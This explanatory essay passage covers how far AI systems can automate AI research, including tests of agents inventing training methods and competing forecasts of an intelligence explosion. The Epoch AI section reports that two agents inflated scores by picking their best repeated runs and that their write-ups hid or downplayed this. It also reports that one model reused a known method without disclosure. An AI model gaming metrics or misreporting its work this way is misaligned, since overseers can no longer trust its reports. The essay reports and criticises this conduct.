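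A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible shows the same division of labour. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* notes that four recent improvements are listed as having had help from AI systems. But people came up with some of the deeper ones, including Muon, a new rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. Muon cut the training time by 21 per cent in October 2024. The essay also describes an AI method that wrote a kernel more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The experts who set the problem said the strategy was like that of the best human entries, "but executed better".

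### Inventing a training method

A better training method affects every later model that uses it, so an AI system that invented one would change the process that produces its successors. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested this ability by asking AI agents to match an invention that human researchers had made but the agents had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

Epoch AI asked two AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each agent had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI then compared their improvement over the existing technique with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human invention in which a model teaches itself by using its earlier mistakes. Both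 agents had finished training too early to know about SDPO.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and some of its gain came from repeating nearly identical runs. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent after correcting for both, and Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying methods it had already learned. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent in the full report, close enough to zero that the summary describes it as a failure to improve performance.

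Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating runs and picking the best. Training involves chance, so repeated runs of the same technique get different scores. If the scores typically vary by one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half points above the true level, even if the technique is useless. Records of the agents' reasoning show that both knew that picking the best run would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeated runs.

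This matters for a loop without people in it. If an AI company had adopted these techniques based on the write-ups, it would have slowed down training in one case and gained almost nothing in the other. The next cycle would have started from a worse recipe and a false record of what worked. Owen and Bye point out that people had to check all of the agents' claims, which reduces the benefit of using them. The checkers were a necessary part of the improver, as Lenat was when EURISKO's rules began inflating their own scores.

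While Epoch AI was finishing the work, companies released newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave the original paper to Fable 5. None of these attempts matched the human result, so the agents had trouble carrying out the idea as well as thinking of it. These results don't show how well the newer models would do with a method that wasn't in their training data.

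The test was demanding because Epoch AI chose a human idea that had already succeeded. Many researchers try ideas that fail, and a typical one with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either. A company could also run thousands of agents and keep the best result, if it could tell which one was best. So the test is good evidence that a single agent could not reliably replace the inventors of a successful method, but weaker evidence about what a large group of agents could do.

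In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents using human judgement instead of a score. They gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both answers. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may favour their own approach to a question. However, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which discusses the two cases, makes a good argument for this kind of test. Most benchmarks use tasks whose results are easy to verify, but much AI research produces results that are not.

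Newer models still have difficulty with less tidy work. In an article on how well Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra handle practical work, Hong (November 2026) reported on six models that attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

AI systems now change much of the code in the loop and run a growing share of its experiments, while people still supply most of the new methods and judge the results. The improver still changes every few months, because each new model replaces the last. Companies already have a partial version of Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement if it requires only that the improver gets better as a result of its own work, but these tests found very little of it if AI must also invent the methods that make the next model better.

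### Where the forecasts part

People who accept most of this evidence still expect very different things. The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues has more than 20 authors, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, all writing in a personal capacity. They think automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. According to Stan, they tentatively extrapolate that AI could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028. They don't treat an explosion as certain. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, lists the obstacles they mention: limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs.

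The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects automation sooner. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors say that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

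Ege Erdil, who worked on the estimate of research returns for chess programs, expects full automation to take longer. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. But Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that full automation would be enough to cause one. Naam argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving faster than nearly any other technology, but sees no sign of a runaway. He argues that companies have kept up the pace only by spending exponentially more, that they may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing down,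 and that large increases in AI use bring sharply diminishing returns. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in computing for coding models is consistent with diminishing returns, since nobody suggests that its research became 100 times as fast.

Part of the disagreement is about when AI will be able to do all the research, on which Erdil and the AI Futures Project differ by more than a decade. Naam's objection doesn't depend on the date, because it concerns the returns to research when a company adds AI researchers much faster than chips. Chan and colleagues think that a workforce equivalent to millions of people, growing with each improvement, might overcome diminishing returns. Naam thinks the available data are evidence against this.

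These forecasts require enough improvement from all the layers together, whether or not AI replaces the transformer. A new architecture could raise the returns to research, but so could better data or a new training method.

### Replies to Naam

The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay, writes in his introduction that the case rests on many assumptions. He also doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman in most ways soon, with or without an explosion. This is a reason to prepare for very capable AI, but it does not affect Naam's argument about the loop.

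The loop may be stronger than Naam thinks. Cunningham and colleagues also found it too weak to sustain acceleration, but by a much smaller margin. They estimate 9 per cent for the present loop, against a threshold of 15 per cent, which is about 1.7 times as high. The 9 per cent estimate relies on engineers' own reports, so it could easily be too high.

Either gap could also close. If the loop's strength doubled every year, a gap of 1.7 times would close in about nine months, and a gap of 5 to 10 times in two to three and a half years. No good evidence supports any particular rate. But the loop could get much stronger as AI takes over the last parts of the work, for the same reason that automating 90 per cent of research speeds it up far more than automating 26 per cent.

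New data also bear on the claim that progress isn't accelerating. In November 2026, two months after Naam's essay, OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

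This could be a sign of AI speeding up its own development, but it could also have a more ordinary explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it succeeded, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. The timing fits, since the change in the trend coincides with a model that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as bringing together two years of research.

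If OpenAI was catching up, its progress should slow again once the backlog is used up. If AI research assistance is the cause, the faster pace should continue or increase, and other companies that use AI as heavily should speed up too, even if they had no backlog. A few months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and growing computing budgets could keep the pace high in either case.

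To remove much of this confusion, Davidson suggests that companies train models with their newest methods at the previous year's scale and publish how much computation the older methods would need to match the result. Naam's estimate would look too pessimistic if efficiency at a fixed scale rose faster than research effort, and about right if companies needed more and more AI researchers to get the same improvement, however much of the work those researchers were doing.
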